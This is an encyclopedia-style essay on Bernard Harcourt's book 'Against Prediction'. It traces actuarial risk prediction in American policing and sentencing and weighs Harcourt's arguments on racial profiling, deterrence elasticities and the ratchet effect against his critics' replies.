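# Bernard Harcourt's "Against Prediction": the case against statistical risk prediction in policing and punishment

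## Statistical prediction in criminal justice and the case for it

In *Against Prediction* (2006), the American legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that police, courts and parole boards should not, by default, act on statistical forecasts of who will commit crimes. Harcourt was then a law professor at the University of Chicago and had already written *Illusion of Order* (2001), a critique of "broken windows" policing, the strategy of cracking down on minor disorder to prevent serious crime.

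Harcourt makes three objections to statistical prediction. Concentrating police attention on a higher-offending group may raise total crime, if the people whom the police neglect respond to policing more strongly than the people they watch. It also makes the group a larger share of prisoners than of offenders, which makes it harder for its members to get work and schooling. And the apparent success of prediction has changed what people consider just punishment, so that a sentence now depends mainly on past convictions as a stand-in for future danger. He proposes random selection instead of prediction.

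Harcourt takes the terms "clinical" and "actuarial", which recur throughout the dispute, from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In an earlier article on the same history, *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (2003), Harcourt calls a prediction clinical when it relies mainly on the subjective judgment of an experienced decision maker, such as a parole officer or a psychiatrist. An actuarial prediction combines information by a fixed rule and produces a probability based on how often people with the same characteristics offended in the past.

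Harcourt's book defines actuarial decisions as those that rest on correlations between the traits of groups and the rates at which those groups offend, not "simply on probabilities" (quoted in Barnes, 2008, *Against Judgment*). Jurors who convict also judge probability, since they decide that the defendant very probably did it and can be wrong. But they rely on evidence about this defendant and this crime, such as a fingerprint, a witness or a motive. Their decision would be actuarial if they convicted a man of burglary because men of his age and record commit most of the burglaries in his district.

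### From Burgess to the present

Actuarial prediction entered American criminal justice through parole. Illinois, like most states in the early twentieth century, had moved to indeterminate sentences, under which the judge imposed a wide range of years and a parole board decided when the prisoner had reformed enough to leave. But in the mid-1920s, a supervisor of paroles and three assistants had to judge all of the state's more than seven thousand prisoners. Harcourt recounts that they never reached some cases and spent two or three minutes on each of the others.

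The chairman of the board asked three professors to study the system, and one of them, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, looked for a way to forecast who would succeed on parole. His team went through the records of three thousand paroled men. He settled on twenty-one factors, among them the type of offense, work record, criminal record, age, neighborhood, race or nationality, and "social type", with categories such as hobo, gangster and ne'er-do-well. A man earned one point for each factor on which his category had a lower parole violation rate than the average for all the men, so scores could run from 0 to 21. Burgess then tabulated violations by score and found that 1.5 percent of men with sixteen points or more had violated parole, compared with 76 percent of those with two to four points.

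The study appeared in 1928, Illinois introduced the method in 1933, and by 1935 the prison at Joliet was using it. Ferris Laune, the state's first prison actuary, worked there. Stevenson and Cox (2026) write in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that Laune and Nathan Leopold, a prisoner serving life for a notorious murder, tried to build a tool from inmates' hunches about one another. Clark Tibbitts, who had assisted Burgess, produced a version with "white marks" for favorable traits and "black marks" for unfavorable ones, which included being Black.

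For three decades Illinois was the only state using a prediction instrument. According to *History, Race, and Prediction* (Gross 2008), a review of the book, California and the federal government adopted instruments in the 1970s, and twenty-six more states had followed by 2004, bringing the total to twenty-eight states. This growth is a little odd, because many states were giving up parole at the same time. The tools also became simpler as most of the family and neighborhood background dropped out and criminal history came to dominate, although the most popular instrument of the early 2000s, the Level of Services Inventory-Revised, used a long list of factors again. Race took longer to disappear than one might expect. Barnes notes that a California parole instrument of the 1970s used it as one of only four factors.

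The practice Harcourt wrote about has since spread well beyond parole. Stevenson and Cox report that courts in more than 1,000 American counties use risk tools in decisions about bail and pretrial detention, and that at least twenty-seven states use them in sentencing. Parole boards still rely on them, and officials consult them when assigning prisoners to institutions, setting probation supervision levels and responding to domestic violence calls. Designers no longer include race as a factor, but many of the factors they use correlate strongly with it.

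### Two tools at work

Virginia's instrument for sex offenders shows how a risk score can affect a sentence. Since 2001 the state's sentencing commission has given judges a worksheet for people convicted of rape and other sexual assaults. The worksheet assigns points for the offender's age, schooling and employment, his relationship to the victim, the place of the offense, his earlier arrests and imprisonment, and any earlier treatment. Totals range from 0 to 65, and a total below 28 leaves the recommended sentencing range unchanged. At 28 the top of the range goes up by half, at 34 it doubles, and at 44 it quadruples. If the top of the ordinary range is ten years, the recommended range extends to fifteen years for a man who scores 30 and to forty for a man who scores 45.

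Some of these inputs describe the crime, but age, schooling and employment do not. If two men commit the same act against victims of the same age, an unemployed thirty-year-old will be closer to the threshold than a fifty-year-old with a job. Virginia's guidelines were advisory in 2004, and a high score did not change the bottom of the range, so a judge could still pass the ordinary sentence. But the instrument allowed a longer sentence within the guidelines because of what other men with similar traits had done after their release.

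Tax enforcement works on the same principle with a very different population. The US Internal Revenue Service can audit only a small fraction of returns, and since the late 1960s it has scored them with a formula called the discriminant function. To build the formula, the agency audited a random sample of returns in great detail and worked out which combinations of entries went with underpaid tax. It then applied the resulting weights to every return it received. Examiners look first at the returns with high scores. Few people object to this, and Harcourt's critics can fairly ask why a method that seems sensible for finding tax cheats should become suspect when the police use it to find drug couriers. Harcourt has to reply that the method is not obviously sensible for finding tax cheats either.

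### The case for prediction

Much of the appeal of statistical prediction is that it promises better use of scarce resources. Suppose 10% of drivers in one group carry drugs and 5% in another do. A patrol with time for a hundred searches will find ten offenders if it searches only the first group and five if it searches only the second. The same reasoning applies to auditors' hours and prison cells. However, the calculation depends on the two rates staying fixed, and drivers may change their behavior once they see whom the police are stopping.

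Selective incapacitation applies this reasoning to sentencing. It gives longer prison terms to the people most likely to reoffend, because they cannot commit crimes against the public while they are locked up. If one burglar would commit twenty burglaries in the next year and another would commit one, imprisoning the first for that year prevents twenty times as many burglaries as imprisoning the second. Research on criminal careers made this approach look promising. Marvin Wolfgang and his colleagues followed nearly ten thousand boys born in Philadelphia in 1945, and reported in 1972 that about 6 percent of them accounted for more than half of the offenses police recorded for the group. A state that could identify that 6 percent might reduce both crime and the number of prisoners.

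Wolfgang's team identified those boys afterwards, but a sentencing judge has to identify them in advance. Miller and Morris, in *Predictions of Dangerousness*, warned that police, prosecutors, legislatures and parole boards were building selective policies faster than anyone could validate or justify them. The label "high risk" can also suggest a greater risk than the estimate behind it. In an example that Stevenson and Cox give, it might mean a 45 percent chance of arrest for a new crime within a year, in which case fifty-five of every hundred people with that label would go the year without such an arrest.

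Defenders reply that the alternative to a statistical forecast is usually a worse forecast, since judges and parole boards without a score still have to judge whether someone is dangerous. Burgess's table, for example, looked like progress compared with the two-minute interviews in Illinois. Eaglin's *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* (2019) opposes the tools but fairly summarizes the case for them, which is that they do better what people already try to do, can keep improving, and may help reduce needless imprisonment. The advocates have good evidence on accuracy. In 1954 Meehl reviewed some twenty comparisons of simple statistical rules with trained clinicians, most of them from outside criminal justice, and found that the rules did at least as well in nearly every one. Half a century of further research has mostly supported his finding. The Council of State Governments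 Justice Center's *Risk Assessment Instruments in Correctional Settings* (2013) describes unstructured judgments of risk as "not particularly accurate" but still in common use.

There is less evidence on whether better forecasts lead to better results. Eaglin cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which found that introducing risk tools in Virginia did not reduce imprisonment overall. An accurate forecast can still change little if judges ignore it or lengthen some sentences as much as they shorten others. Collins (2018), in *Punishing Risk*, points out that the people who built many of these tools warned against using them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, nevertheless endorsed that use when it revised the sentencing provisions of its Model Penal Code.

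Advocates also value score sheets because they are written down. A prisoner's lawyer can check the addition, a researcher can test whether the factors still predict anything, and a legislature can remove a factor it finds offensive, as happened with race. Nobody can examine a parole officer's intuition in these ways. This advantage depends on publication. Virginia's worksheet is public, while the Internal Revenue Service keeps its formula secret so that taxpayers cannot tailor their returns to it.

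The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives the philosophical defense in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argues that all judgment generalizes, so nobody can treat each person as an individual in the sense that critics of profiling often intend when they say the state should do so. A rule that retires airline pilots at sixty treats a healthy pilot of sixty-one as a member of a class. Testing each pilot instead still relies on classes, because the doctor infers from a pilot's result what usually happens to people with similar results. A juror who believes an eyewitness likewise relies on a view about how often such witnesses are right. The useful questions about a generalization are therefore whether it is accurate and whether a particular use of it does some special harm. Schauer thinks racial profiling does such harm because of race. Gross contrasts Schauer's conclusion,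 that "the problem is about race", with Harcourt's reversal of it, that the problem with racial profiling "is about the profiling, not about race".

Schauer's argument defeats the simplest complaint against actuarial methods, that they judge people by the statistics of groups they belong to. It also weakens Harcourt's distinction between juries and actuarial methods, although some difference remains. Jurors generalize about how reliable a piece of evidence is about a past act, whereas actuaries generalize about how often people like the defendant commit crimes. Harcourt's book does not depend on the simple complaint, however. His three objections concern what happens when officials act on a generalization, and they could hold even if the generalization were perfectly accurate.

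### Individuals or populations

The two sides also disagree about where prediction came from, which affects what they think it is for. The best-known account before Harcourt's is by Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon, who in 1992 described a "new penology" that had emerged in the 1970s. In the passages that Gross quotes, the language of probability and risk replaces both clinical diagnosis and retributive judgment, and officials turn from rehabilitation and crime control to running their own system efficiently. They expect a high rate of reoffending and plan for it. Incapacitation suits this outlook because it works by "rearranging the distribution of offenders in society" without changing the offenders or their circumstances. On this account, prediction is a way to manage groups, and its use began when the state stopped focusing on individuals.

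Harcourt thinks prediction was the "kernel" of the turn to individualized punishment, not a later addition to it. The reformers who met in Chicago in 1909 to launch American criminology wanted to fit punishment to "that man" and the cause of his crime. To do so, they proposed to collect data on heredity, temperament, upbringing and home conditions, and to compare how different treatments worked on different kinds of people. That was already a statistical program. Clinical judgment prevailed for the next few decades only because the institutions lacked the money and staff for anything better.

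The dates support Harcourt's account, since Burgess had a working instrument forty years before the new penology is supposed to begin, but the factors it measured fit that account less well. Stevenson and Cox observe that nearly all of the twenty-one factors were fixed by the time of sentencing and that only one, the prisoner's punishment record, reflected his conduct inside. A parole board could learn very little from the instrument about whether a prisoner had reformed. They conclude that it ranked men by a settled criminal tendency, and they trace the idea to eugenic criminology, which attributed crime to inborn defect and separated "normals", who could return to society, from incorrigibles, who could not. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, but so did many educated people of his day, and the list of factors is stronger evidence than his membership. It suggests that, from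 early on, fitting punishment to the individual meant deciding which type of person he was.

Gross raises a different doubt. If Feeley and Simon are right, at least some of the officials who now run these systems are trying only to manage the people who commit crime, not to reduce it, so proof that prediction fails to reduce crime would not trouble them. Harcourt's first objection assumes that the defenders of profiling mean what they say about fighting crime.

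## Whether targeting the higher-risk group reduces crime

Economists who study highway searches have given the most exact version of the claim that profiling makes good use of police time. State troopers on Interstate 95 in Maryland searched Black drivers' cars far more often than white drivers', and judges had to decide whether prejudice was the reason. Judges could not tell from search rates alone, because troopers also react to things like nervousness and dress, which researchers have no data on and which may be correlated with race. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999) wanted a test for prejudice that would work even if race was the only trait recorded.

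### Equal hit rates as a test of bias

In their model, each trooper tries to maximize the number of successful searches, minus the cost of searching. Each driver weighs the gain from carrying drugs against the risk of a search. Suppose an undetected trip is worth $100 to a driver and getting caught would cost him $900. He will carry drugs if troopers search fewer than one in ten drivers like him and stop if they search more. Drivers in another group, for whom the trip is worth $300, will keep carrying drugs until the search rate reaches one in four.

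Troopers also adjust. If searches of one group find drugs more often, troopers will search that group more, its members will carry drugs less often, and the difference in success rates will shrink. Troopers stop shifting when a search is equally likely to succeed in either group, though by then they may be searching one group much more than the other. A trooper who likes searching Black drivers for its own sake would continue past that point, and his hit rate for them would fall below his hit rate for white drivers. Equal hit rates therefore indicate no bias, even if the search rates are very unequal.

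The economists applied the test to 1,590 searches that Maryland troopers recorded from January 1995 to January 1999, under a legal settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Black drivers accounted for 63 percent of the searches but, by an earlier count, only 18 percent of the motorists on the road. In a later draft, Knowles and colleagues report that troopers found drugs in 34 percent of their searches of Black drivers and 32 percent of their searches of white drivers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The rate for Hispanic drivers was 11 percent, which is evidence of bias under the test, although there were only 97 such searches. Lawyers for the ACLU had already cited nearly equal hit rates in Maryland as proof that the police had no need to target Black drivers, whereas the economists took the equal rates as a sign that the police were not prejudiced against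 Black drivers.

The answer also depends on which drug finds are counted. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (2001) says the data would suggest bias against white drivers if troopers cared only about finding large amounts of drugs. Barnes's *Assessing the Counterfactual* (2005) studied searches on the same highway and found that race was the strongest predictor for identifying traffickers, but that the Black drivers whom troopers might search were more likely than others to be innocent.

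### Hits and crimes

Harcourt (2004), in *Rethinking Racial Profiling*, objects that the troopers in this model are pursuing the wrong goal. He argues that police should try to reduce crime and the costs of policing, not to raise the share of searches that succeed. The two goals can conflict because a force with fixed hours can search one group more only by searching another less. Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, gives the example of American tax auditors, who singled out drywall contractors and car dealers in the mid-1990s. He expects that the contractors and dealers cheated less as a result, but that accountants and bankers noticed they were less likely to be audited and some of them cheated more.

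The overall effect on crime depends on how strongly each group responds to policing. Economists measure this by the elasticity of offending, the percentage by which a group's offending falls when the policing it faces rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, 10 percent more searches lead to 5 percent less offending. A fair comparison also requires what Harcourt calls the natural offending rate, the rate at which a group offends when police search at random. Hit rates are a poor guide to this rate because police pick out people who look suspicious, which usually makes hit rates much higher, and because profiling itself changes how often each group offends.

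The following illustration shows how profiling can raise crime while appearing to succeed. The offending rates of 6 and 8 percent come from Harcourt's example, as reproduced in Diggit Magazine, and the responses to policing are invented. A road carries 8,000 majority drivers and 2,000 minority drivers, and the police have time for 1,000 searches. They search at random within each group, so the hit rate equals the offending rate. Each percentage point increase in a group's search rate lowers its offending rate by 0.4 points for the majority and 0.1 points for the minority, and each decrease raises it by the same amount.

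| | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Searches, random | 800 (10%) | 200 (10%) | 1,000 |
| Offenders, random | 480 (6%) | 160 (8%) | 640 |
| Searches, profiling | 600 (7.5%) | 400 (20%) | 1,000 |
| Offenders, profiling | 560 (7%) | 140 (7%) | 700 |

Moving 200 searches from the majority to the minority lowers the majority's search rate by 2.5 points, so its offending rate rises by one point. The minority's search rate rises by 10 points, and its offending rate falls by one point. Both groups now offend at 7 percent, so the force passes the economists' test for bias. Its searches catch 70 offenders instead of 64, but there are 60 more offenders on the road.

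The general condition comes from looking at a single search. Moving one search from the majority to the minority deters 0.1 of an offender in the minority and adds 0.4 of an offender in the majority, a net gain of 0.3, and 200 such moves produce the extra 60. The sizes of the groups cancel out, since one search is a larger share of a small group but acts on fewer people. Profiling therefore backfires when the minority's response, in percentage points, is the weaker one. That response equals a group's elasticity multiplied by its offending rate and divided by its search rate. If both groups start with the same search rate, it drops out of the comparison, and profiling backfires only if

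minority elasticity ÷ majority elasticity < majority offending rate ÷ minority offending rate.

Here the right-hand side is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. The elasticities in the illustration are about 0.125 for the minority and 0.67 for the majority, a ratio of about 0.19, so the condition holds easily. It would fail if the minority's elasticity were only slightly lower than the majority's. At 0.6, for example, each search moved to the minority would deter 0.48 of an offender there and add only 0.4 in the majority, so profiling would reduce crime.

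Harcourt sometimes overlooks this. In *Muslim Profiles* he writes that targeting a group with a lower elasticity will increase crime overall. He also treats parallel offending curves as showing equal elasticities, but they show equal responses in percentage points, which means the group that offends more has the lower elasticity. In the same paper, he correctly notes that crime has gone up if the two groups' offending rates meet above the old average for everyone. In his illustration they meet at 7 percent, above the old average of 6.4 percent.

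The condition becomes harder to meet as the gap between the groups' offending rates widens. If the minority offends four times as often, its elasticity must be less than a quarter of the majority's. Harcourt estimates that, for terrorist attacks in the United States, the group that police would profile offends at least a hundred times as often as everyone else. For profiling to backfire through deterrence alone, that group's elasticity would have to be less than a hundredth of everyone else's. His argument about terrorism therefore needs a different mechanism, and he argues that terrorist organizations can recruit people who do not fit the profile or switch to another kind of attack.

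Harcourt (2009), in *Henry Louis Gates, Jr., Racial Profiling, and the Review Committee*, calls it the "conservative assumption" that the group that offends more responds less to punishment. His reason, given in *Minority Report* (Harcourt, 2011), is that most explanations for a group's higher offending also suggest that punishment has less effect on it. People with few legal ways to earn a living, for example, may offend more and also be harder to deter. This is a sensible guess, but it only supports the claim that the group's elasticity is lower, not that it is low enough to meet the condition. A group might also offend more because many of its members are nearly indifferent between committing crime and not, and those people would respond strongly to a small change in the risk of punishment.

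### What the critics dispute

Margalioth (2008), in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, replies that profiling is always efficient if the police implement it properly. They can target the group that responds most to policing, even if another group offends more. In the illustration, they would make all 1,000 searches among the majority. Majority offending would fall to 5 percent and minority offending would rise to 9 percent. That would leave 580 offenders, fewer than under random search, although only 50 of the searches would succeed.

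Margalioth is right that some unequal division of searches will usually reduce crime more than an equal one. But the police would have to know how each group responds to searches, accept a lower hit rate, and explain to the public why they were ignoring the group with more offenders. Few advocates of profiling have that policy in mind, so his reply supports profiling in principle but does not defend the practice that Harcourt attacks.

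Barnes also thinks that Harcourt blames the wrong thing. Police in the economists' model fail to minimize crime because nobody has given them that goal, and a force with that goal could use prediction to pursue it. She sees why hit rates are tempting, because an officer learns at once whether a search has succeeded, while the effect of policing on people the officer never meets is hard to measure. The underlying distinction was not new. *Book* (2020), a review on an economics blog, finds it in a 2003 article by Black, Smith, Berger and Noel on profiling people who claim unemployment insurance. The people most likely to stay out of work may not be the ones a program helps most.

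The sociologist Peter Moskos, reviewing the book for the *American Journal of Sociology*, doubts that offenders make these calculations. He writes that many street criminals do not think far enough ahead to weigh differences in sentence length. Drug dealing is also racially segregated, so a supplier who loses Black couriers will probably send more Black couriers rather than hire white ones. If Moskos is right and nobody responds to policing, profiling cannot increase crime in the way Harcourt describes. In the illustration, the police would catch more people, making 68 successful searches instead of 64, while the number of offenders stayed at 640. Harcourt would then have to rely on his second objection, about the harm that lopsided punishment does to the profiled group.

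Some evidence suggests that drivers respond to policing. *Endogenous Driving Behavior in Tests of Racial Profiling* (2021) compares daylight, when police can more easily see a driver's race, with darkness. Among the motorists police stopped in Massachusetts and Tennessee, only Black motorists drove more slowly in daylight, and the difference was concentrated among the faster drivers. Speeding is easier to give up than drug trafficking, but the result counts against any claim that a profiled group ignores the police.

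Shalizi, in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, accepts the argument as a proof within its model. He particularly likes that it requires no planning or coordination by criminals, only some sensitivity to the risk of getting caught. He also stresses that nobody knows the elasticities, and concludes that in every controversial case there is no reason to think profiling helps. Harcourt concedes in the book, in a sentence Moskos quotes, that "we have no good idea how the elasticities compare". Without knowing that, we can't confidently claim that profiling reduces crime, but we also can't claim that it probably increases crime. Someone who assumed equal elasticities for lack of anything better would conclude that profiling reduces crime, because the ratio of the elasticities would be one, which is always above the threshold when the minority offends more.

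### The evidence

In the book's seventh chapter, Harcourt tests his argument on highway searches because they had produced the most data. More than four hundred police agencies were by then reporting on their searches, and most of the reports showed that police searched Black and Hispanic motorists disproportionately. Harcourt acknowledges that the data contain neither elasticities nor natural offending rates, so he relies on "reasonable conjectures" from the best available evidence. He separates people who carry drugs for their own use from traffickers, since racial differences may not be the same in both groups. In his 2004 article, he concludes that profiling "may increase" the number of people transporting drugs. This caution is appropriate because he has shown that such an increase is theoretically possible but has not measured it.

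Heaton's *Understanding the Effects of Anti-Profiling Policies* (2010) comes closer to measuring how crime changes when police reduce enforcement against minorities. After a racial profiling scandal pushed New Jersey toward race-neutral policing, annual arrests of minorities for motor vehicle theft fell by an estimated 16 to 33 percent, and vehicle theft rose in areas where minorities lived. Heaton's elasticity estimates did not suggest that minorities respond to policing differently from the general population. He found similar patterns in Maryland, which had gone through its own scandal several years earlier.

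This is the most direct evidence on Harcourt's first objection, and it counts against him. If the elasticities are equal, shifting police attention toward a group with a higher natural offending rate reduces crime. But failing to detect a difference in elasticities does not prove they are equal, and car thieves may not behave like drug couriers. Some of the extra thefts may also have occurred because fewer thieves were in jail, not because deterrence was weaker.

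Research on the size of police forces provides weaker evidence. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, by Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, estimates that each additional officer prevents about 0.1 homicides, and that the effect per head of population is twice as large for Black victims as for white ones. An effect per head is closer than a percentage to the measure required to test the condition, so this finding also gives Harcourt little support. But the study is about victims, and about hiring more police rather than moving them from one group to another.

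The evidence from Texas is more favorable to Harcourt. In *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, Feigenberg and Miller found that highway troopers searched Black and Hispanic motorists more than twice as often as white motorists after a stop, yet were no more likely to find contraband. Under the economists' model, this pattern would indicate an efficient force. But when Feigenberg and Miller compared search behavior across and within troopers, they concluded that troopers could find more contraband with the same total number of searches by searching every group at the same rate. Profiling there did not maximize hits, so the objection to it does not depend on elasticities.

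Harcourt's best evidence that people shift their behavior in response to enforcement comes from studies of terrorism. The economist William Landes estimated that metal detectors and compulsory screening at American airports, introduced in 1973, prevented between 41 and 67 hijackings. Later studies that Harcourt reviews found that other attacks, including assassinations and hostage takings, increased. But airports screened every passenger, so these studies show that attackers changed their methods, not that one group replaced another. Harcourt found no empirical study of racial profiling against terrorism.

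### Risk tools and confinement

Harcourt applies the same reasoning to the tools that courts use. If high scorers receive longer sentences and everyone else receives shorter ones, everyone else has less reason to avoid crime. The argument is less convincing here than for highway policing, because drivers can see whom the police are stopping, while a person considering a burglary is unlikely to know what score a worksheet would give him. There is also little evidence. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's tools did not reduce imprisonment overall, which suggests that a tool may change little, but the finding does not show whether low scorers became more willing to commit crimes.

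Harcourt extends his argument to programs meant to help. His "toughest case" is a city using risk scores to find young people who need mentoring, as Chicago had begun to do for those likely to become victims of gun violence. He opposes this too, because he thinks the loss to lower-risk youths would probably outweigh the gain. This is another guess about who responds most, and a less plausible one, since a mentor may well do more for a teenager in danger of getting shot than for one who is not.

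The elasticity model also leaves out selective incapacitation, in which confinement prevents crime whether or not it deters anyone. Harcourt grants that profiling will catch more offenders at first and that confining them prevents crimes. In the illustration, profiling catches six more offenders but leads 60 more people to offend. To offset this increase, each extra arrest would have to prevent as much crime as ten of the new offenders commit. That is conceivable for prolific burglars but much less likely for drug couriers, if suppliers replace them as easily as Moskos believes.

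### An experiment

Barnes proposes an experiment to find out how drivers respond to police tactics. On randomly chosen days, highway police would use a profile to decide whom to stop and search. On the other days, they would flip a weighted coin to decide which speeding drivers to stop and ask for consent to a search. Nearly all drivers speed. The days without profiling would provide the natural offending rates, and comparing them with the profiling days would show which method finds more drugs. Barnes also expects the data to show each group's elasticity. She prefers this experiment to searching at random every day, which would not show how drivers react to a change in tactics.

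She admits that some drivers would refuse a search, that a few would obey every traffic law, and that the design might not work outside highway policing. She does not mention that a driver who cannot tell a random day from a profiling day has no reason to behave differently on the two. Switching methods from day to day would therefore measure deterrence badly, though it would measure hit rates well. To measure elasticities, the police would have to keep each method in place for months, or use different methods on different roads, and let drivers learn which one they faced.

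## Whether prediction distorts who is arrested and imprisoned

Harcourt's second objection is that profiling makes the people arrested less representative of the people who offend, and that this gap grows as police use one year's arrests to plan the next year's searches. He calls the growth a ratchet effect. The objection does not depend on how people react to policing. The gap follows from simple arithmetic, but its growth depends on further assumptions, which his critics attack.

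### The gap after one round of searches

The road in the earlier illustration has 8,000 majority drivers, who offend at 6 percent, and 2,000 minority drivers, who offend at 8 percent. This version assumes that searches deter nobody. The minority accounts for 160 of the 640 offenders, or 25 percent. If police make 1,000 searches at random, they catch 16 minority drivers and 48 majority drivers, so the minority is also 25 percent of arrests. If they direct 400 of the searches at the minority, they catch 32 minority drivers and 36 majority drivers. The minority is then 47 percent of arrests but still 25 percent of offenders. Harcourt's own example, which Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling* retells, uses a city of a million people and 10,000 searches and produces the same percentages.

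The size of this gap has nothing to do with how much more the minority offends:

minority arrests ÷ majority arrests = (minority searches ÷ majority searches) × (8 ÷ 6)

minority offenders ÷ majority offenders = (minority drivers ÷ majority drivers) × (8 ÷ 6)

The offending rates enter both lines in the same way. If police search at random within each group, a group's share of arrests matches its share of offenders only when its share of searches matches its share of the population. Any profile that raises a group's share of searches above its share of the population will therefore overrepresent that group among arrests relative to its share of offenders, even if the profile is accurate and the police are unprejudiced.

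A minority driver carrying drugs now has a 20 percent chance of being searched, compared with 7.5 percent for a majority driver, and so is more likely to be caught. Harcourt thinks this is unjust. In a passage that Moskos quotes, he writes that everyone who commits a crime should have "the same likelihood of being apprehended", whatever their race, class or other irrelevant traits. Innocent drivers face the same unequal odds of a search.

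If the nearly equal hit rates in Maryland reflected how often drivers in each group were offending, Black drivers would have been roughly a fifth of the offenders but two-thirds of the people caught. That is a large assumption, since troopers do not search at random.

Sentencing can widen the gap further. Suppose courts use risk scores and, as a result, the minority drivers in the illustration serve terms 50 percent longer than the others. They would then make up 57 percent of the prisoners at any time, compared with 47 percent of arrests.

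### How the gap could grow

Harcourt defines the ratchet as a "disproportionality that grows over time" (quoted in Diggit Magazine). The disproportion is between the makeup of the offending population and that of what he calls the carceral population, which includes people on probation or parole as well as prisoners. In Barnes's account, police search young Black men more than others because they believe these men are more likely to deal drugs. Young Black men then make up a larger share of the dealers police catch than of all dealers. Police treat the arrest figures as evidence of who deals drugs, update the profile, and search young Black men even more.

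The table shows the process on the illustrative road. Police first search each group in proportion to its size, then divide the searches in each later round according to the arrests in the round before.

| Round | Minority share of searches | Minority share of arrests | Minority share of offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| 3 | 31% | 37% | 25% |
| 4 | 37% | 44% | 25% |

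Each round multiplies the ratio of minority to majority arrests by 8 ÷ 6. Minority drivers make up more than half of all arrests by the fifth round and more than 90 percent by the thirteenth, although no driver has changed his behavior.

The growth occurs only if the groups offend at different rates. If both offended at 6 percent, the multiplier would be one. If police began by directing 40 percent of their searches at the minority out of prejudice, 40 percent of their arrests would be of minority members, and they would take this as a reason to continue. The original bias would not grow, but police could not detect it from the arrest figures.

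Harcourt does not show that this has happened on any actual highway, because the search data lack natural offending rates.

### The costs Harcourt counts

Harcourt is concerned with the harm that follows an arrest. People with criminal records find it harder to get work or stay in school, and their families suffer too. He has also argued that these losses probably lead to more crime, so a lopsided prison population could undermine the purpose of profiling even if searches changed no driver's behavior. The imbalance also affects people who have never broken the law. Harcourt writes in the book, in a passage quoted by Sapir (2008) in *Against Prevention?*, that actuarial methods reinforce "the public perception that certain groups are more prone to crime".

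Harcourt thinks people overlook these harms partly because successful profiling is, in a phrase Gross quotes, "a self-confirming prophecy." The arrests it produces make the link between the group and crime look stronger, so nobody asks how much the profile contributed to that link. Harcourt also blames an enthusiasm for technical expertise, which leads people to simplify their models and then trust the results.

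Harcourt's list of harms does not settle whether profiling adds much harm overall or mostly moves it from one group to another. In the one-round illustration, profiling adds sixteen minority arrests and removes twelve majority arrests. Majority drivers also lose their jobs when they go to prison, so most of the harm has only moved. For the total to rise by much, arrests must do more damage when they fall mainly on one group. This is the part of the argument that most needs measurement, though it may well be true. Employers who have come to associate the group with crime may turn away applicants with clean records, and a neighborhood with many former prisoners has fewer people who can help a teenager find work.

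### The objections and Harcourt's reply

Margalioth, in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, says the ratchet rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that searches deter no one. Profiling would then be perfectly efficient, because each search that police shifted to minority drivers would catch more offenders without encouraging anyone else to offend. The second is that police make an obvious logical mistake. If minority drivers always offend at a higher rate, police who want arrests should search only minority drivers from the first day. The police in Harcourt's account move toward that policy gradually, because in every round they mistake the effect of their own searches for new information about the drivers.

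The objection about deterrence is weaker than it seems. Harcourt deliberately assumes that offenders ignore policing, in order to answer people who believe they do. Deterrence also doesn't remove the problem. In the earlier illustration, where drivers did respond to policing, allocating searches in proportion to past arrests would raise the minority's share of searches to 40 percent. Both groups would then offend at 7 percent, the minority's shares of searches and arrests would be equal, and the ratchet would stop. But the minority would still account for 40 percent of arrests, twice its 20 percent share of offenders.

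Margalioth is right that the police in the table are making a mistake. But the more logical police he describes would produce a worse imbalance, because the minority would make up all arrests from the first round. His objection counts against the gradual mechanism, but it doesn't defend the outcome.

Barnes also treats the ratchet as an error, and thinks police can fix it once they recognize that profiling has skewed their data. The simplest correction is to divide arrests by searches. In the illustration, 32 arrests from 400 searches gives 8 percent and 36 from 600 gives 6 percent, which are the true rates. This works only if police choose whom to search in the same way within each group, so Barnes prefers the unbiased sample that the random days in her experiment would provide.

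Her correction would end the false belief that the minority is 47 percent of offenders, but it would not bring the minority's share of arrests back to 25 percent. A police chief who knew the true rates could still decide to direct more searches at the group with the 8 percent offending rate, and the gap that appears after one round would return. Better statistics therefore solve the problem only for someone who objects to the gap's growth but not to the gap itself.

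Harcourt conceded some points in *A Reader's Companion to Against Prediction* (2008), his reply to Gross, Margalioth and Sapir. Barnes reports that Harcourt acknowledged the ratchet is neither consistent with rational behavior nor justified by rational choice theory. According to Sapir, Harcourt defended it as an argument about costs and benefits, which is why he can make an exception for the gravest crimes. That seems the right way to defend it, but it requires him to weigh the harm against the extra offenders caught, and he has no estimate of the harm.

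Sapir also reports that Harcourt agreed the same objections could apply to clinical judgment whenever it depends on differences between groups in how often they offend. Harcourt had concentrated on actuarial tools because he wanted to answer the strongest case for prediction. His concession fits the highway evidence, where troopers made most of their choices without a score sheet.

### Profiling or race

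Gross accepts much of this but rejects Harcourt's claim that the problem with racial profiling is the profiling, not race. She argues that the history of prediction in American criminal justice is also a history of racial thinking, and that the two cannot be separated. Burgess, who built the Illinois parole instrument, also wrote with Robert Park, the leading Chicago sociologist of "race relations". Gross does not think it is a coincidence that race was one of the predictors of parole violation.

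Her most striking evidence comes from Southern parole boards. In Alabama in 1940, nearly twice as many Black prisoners as white ones won parole, because white employers were asking for farm hands and domestic servants. Georgia's boards also released many Black prisoners, partly to meet the demand for labor and partly because officials did not take crimes against Black victims seriously. Earlier, when the convict-leasing system needed workers to hire out to private employers, Southern authorities had rounded up Black men on trumped-up charges. Gross concludes that the public association of Black people with crime is much older than actuarial methods. The ratchet therefore cannot have created that association, though it may strengthen it.

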